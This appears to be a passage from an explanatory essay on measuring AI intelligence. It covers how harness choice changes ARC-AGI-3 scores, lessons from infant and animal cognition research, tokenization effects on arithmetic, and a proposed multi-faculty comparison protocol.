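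ARC Prize's results for Astra fit OpenAI's explanation, though OpenAI has an interest in higher scores and sells the service it recommends. With the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much the model reasons, but with the other harness the amount of reasoning hardly matters, as one would expect if the model no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly. Oddly, though, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little when it used the Standard harness.

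Astra's score of 62.7 per cent is the right one to compare with the scores of other companies' models or earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent with the same Standard harness, so Astra was a great improvement. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness. The Next Web pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that its own coverage had made the same mistake.

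Astra scored 99.9 per cent with access to its own earlier reasoning. In a Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency for longer.

Which score is fairer to the model depends on whether losing its reasoning counts as an irrelevant hindrance. People in ARC Prize's tests remembered why they had made their last move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize replies that a truly general intelligence should manage with the notes it chooses to keep. It would help to test people similarly, by having them play each game as a relay in which every player makes one move and leaves a note for the next. If relays did much worse than single players, the Standard harness would be testing players'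 ability to write notes as well as their ability to learn games.

In Levin's view, each harness is a way of interacting with the model, and one of them works far better. Knowing this helps anyone who wants to use Astra. But the claim "Astra learns new games as efficiently as people" is incomplete unless the harness is specified, because the score measures the ability of the model and harness together.

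Harnesses can also add abilities that human players did not have. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For the maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, fights and patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human players could not run code. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with it, compared with an official 30.16 per cent. If Strands used the published games, its developers could have adjusted the harness to suit them, so the score needs an independent check on unpublished games.

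ARC Prize now accepts results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. It says it is not claiming that Astra is a general intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and a system could master them but be unable to handle problems that have neither.

### Lessons from infants and animals

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should test models more the way psychologists test babies and animals. She asks them to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in a system, and to design controls for rival explanations, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. She also asks them to vary the questions, investigate how the system gets its answers, separate performance from competence, and study failures instead of hiding them.

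Her example from infant research shows how long this can take. In a 2007 study, babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Most of the babies then reached for the helper, and the experimenters concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies tended to choose the puppet that had pushed it down, and when it bounced in both places they showed no preference. The leader of the original study replied in 2015 that changes to the scenes might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. Thirty-seven laboratories later repeated the experiment together, and in 2024 they reported no significant preference for the helper.

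AI researchers have less time for exchanges like this, because the model may be obsolete before the second reply. GPT-3 was no longer available for some of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments. Researchers can partly make up for this by publishing their puzzles and code, as both sides of the letter-string dispute did, so that others can repeat the comparison on the next model.

Mitchell also recommends work by Rane and colleagues that applies principles from animal research to language models, with transitive inference as a case study. Transitive inference is the ability to conclude, for example, that Ann is taller than Cath after learning that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cath. The case suits Mitchell's argument because a model may have read the same names in the same order many times, and a tester can use new names to check whether it still draws the conclusion.

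Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as an example of under-attribution. Before a language model receives text, software divides it into tokens, common groups of characters that the model treats as single units. The number 100 may be one token, and a longer number may be several. Language models can fail at sums such as 100100100 + 999999, but their results improve greatly when experimenters reduce the problems that tokens cause. Someone who concluded from the failures alone that the models cannot handle numbers could be underestimating them.

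If a model's tokens group digits in threes from the left, it receives 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, and 12345 as 123 and 45. To add the numbers, it has to combine groups whose place values don't match. If commas make the groups start from the right, the numbers become 1, 234 and 567, and 12 and 345, and the place values match. The sum is the same, so if the model fails without commas but succeeds with them, the failure came from the way it received the numbers. The container that distracted dogs in the hidden-treat tests caused the same kind of problem.

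Tokens may not explain every such failure, though. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 90.8 per cent of questions correctly without reasoning first, and that its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when the questions contained typing errors. Letting the model reason at length did not restore the lost accuracy. The study attributes the drop to tokens, because a misspelled word breaks into unfamiliar pieces. But a typing error can also remove information that any reader would need. Giving people the same misspelled questions would show how much of the drop is specific to the model.

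### A profile instead of a single score

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a protocol for comparing AI systems with people across a wide range of abilities. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

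The protocol works like this:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, and an independent organization should check them.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what share of the people the system outperforms, and how uncertain that figure is.

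The result is a profile of scores, which might put a system above 95 per cent of people in reasoning and below most people in attention. This avoids the problem with Levin's single axis, where one position has to represent many abilities. The main obstacle is practical, since Burnell and colleagues say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

They would normally test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how the parts work and people will use them together. They acknowledge that a model would then seem more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score is no longer evidence of what it remembers. Their rule that people should have the same tools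 would have changed the letter-string comparison, in which GPT-4 could run code and people could not.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system whose profile is above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system could match far fewer people in all ten at once. Suppose it is only just above the median in each faculty, and people's abilities in the ten faculties are unrelated. Only about one person in a thousand would then be in the bottom half for all ten, and so no better than the system at any of them. Boring noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real proportion would be higher. It would still be below half unless each person ranked in the same half of the sample for every faculty.

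A more serious limitation is that the protocol deliberately measures only what a system can do, not how it does it. Two systems could get the same score on puzzles like the row of colours, one by finding the middle and the other by sorting the numbers. Under Mitchell's principles, the tester should find out which rule each system uses. The tester can often do this without examining the system's internals, by including rows such as 5 2 3, where the rules give different answers. A protocol that requires unpublished tasks could also require some tasks of this kind, chosen in advance to separate the intended rule from the most likely shortcuts.
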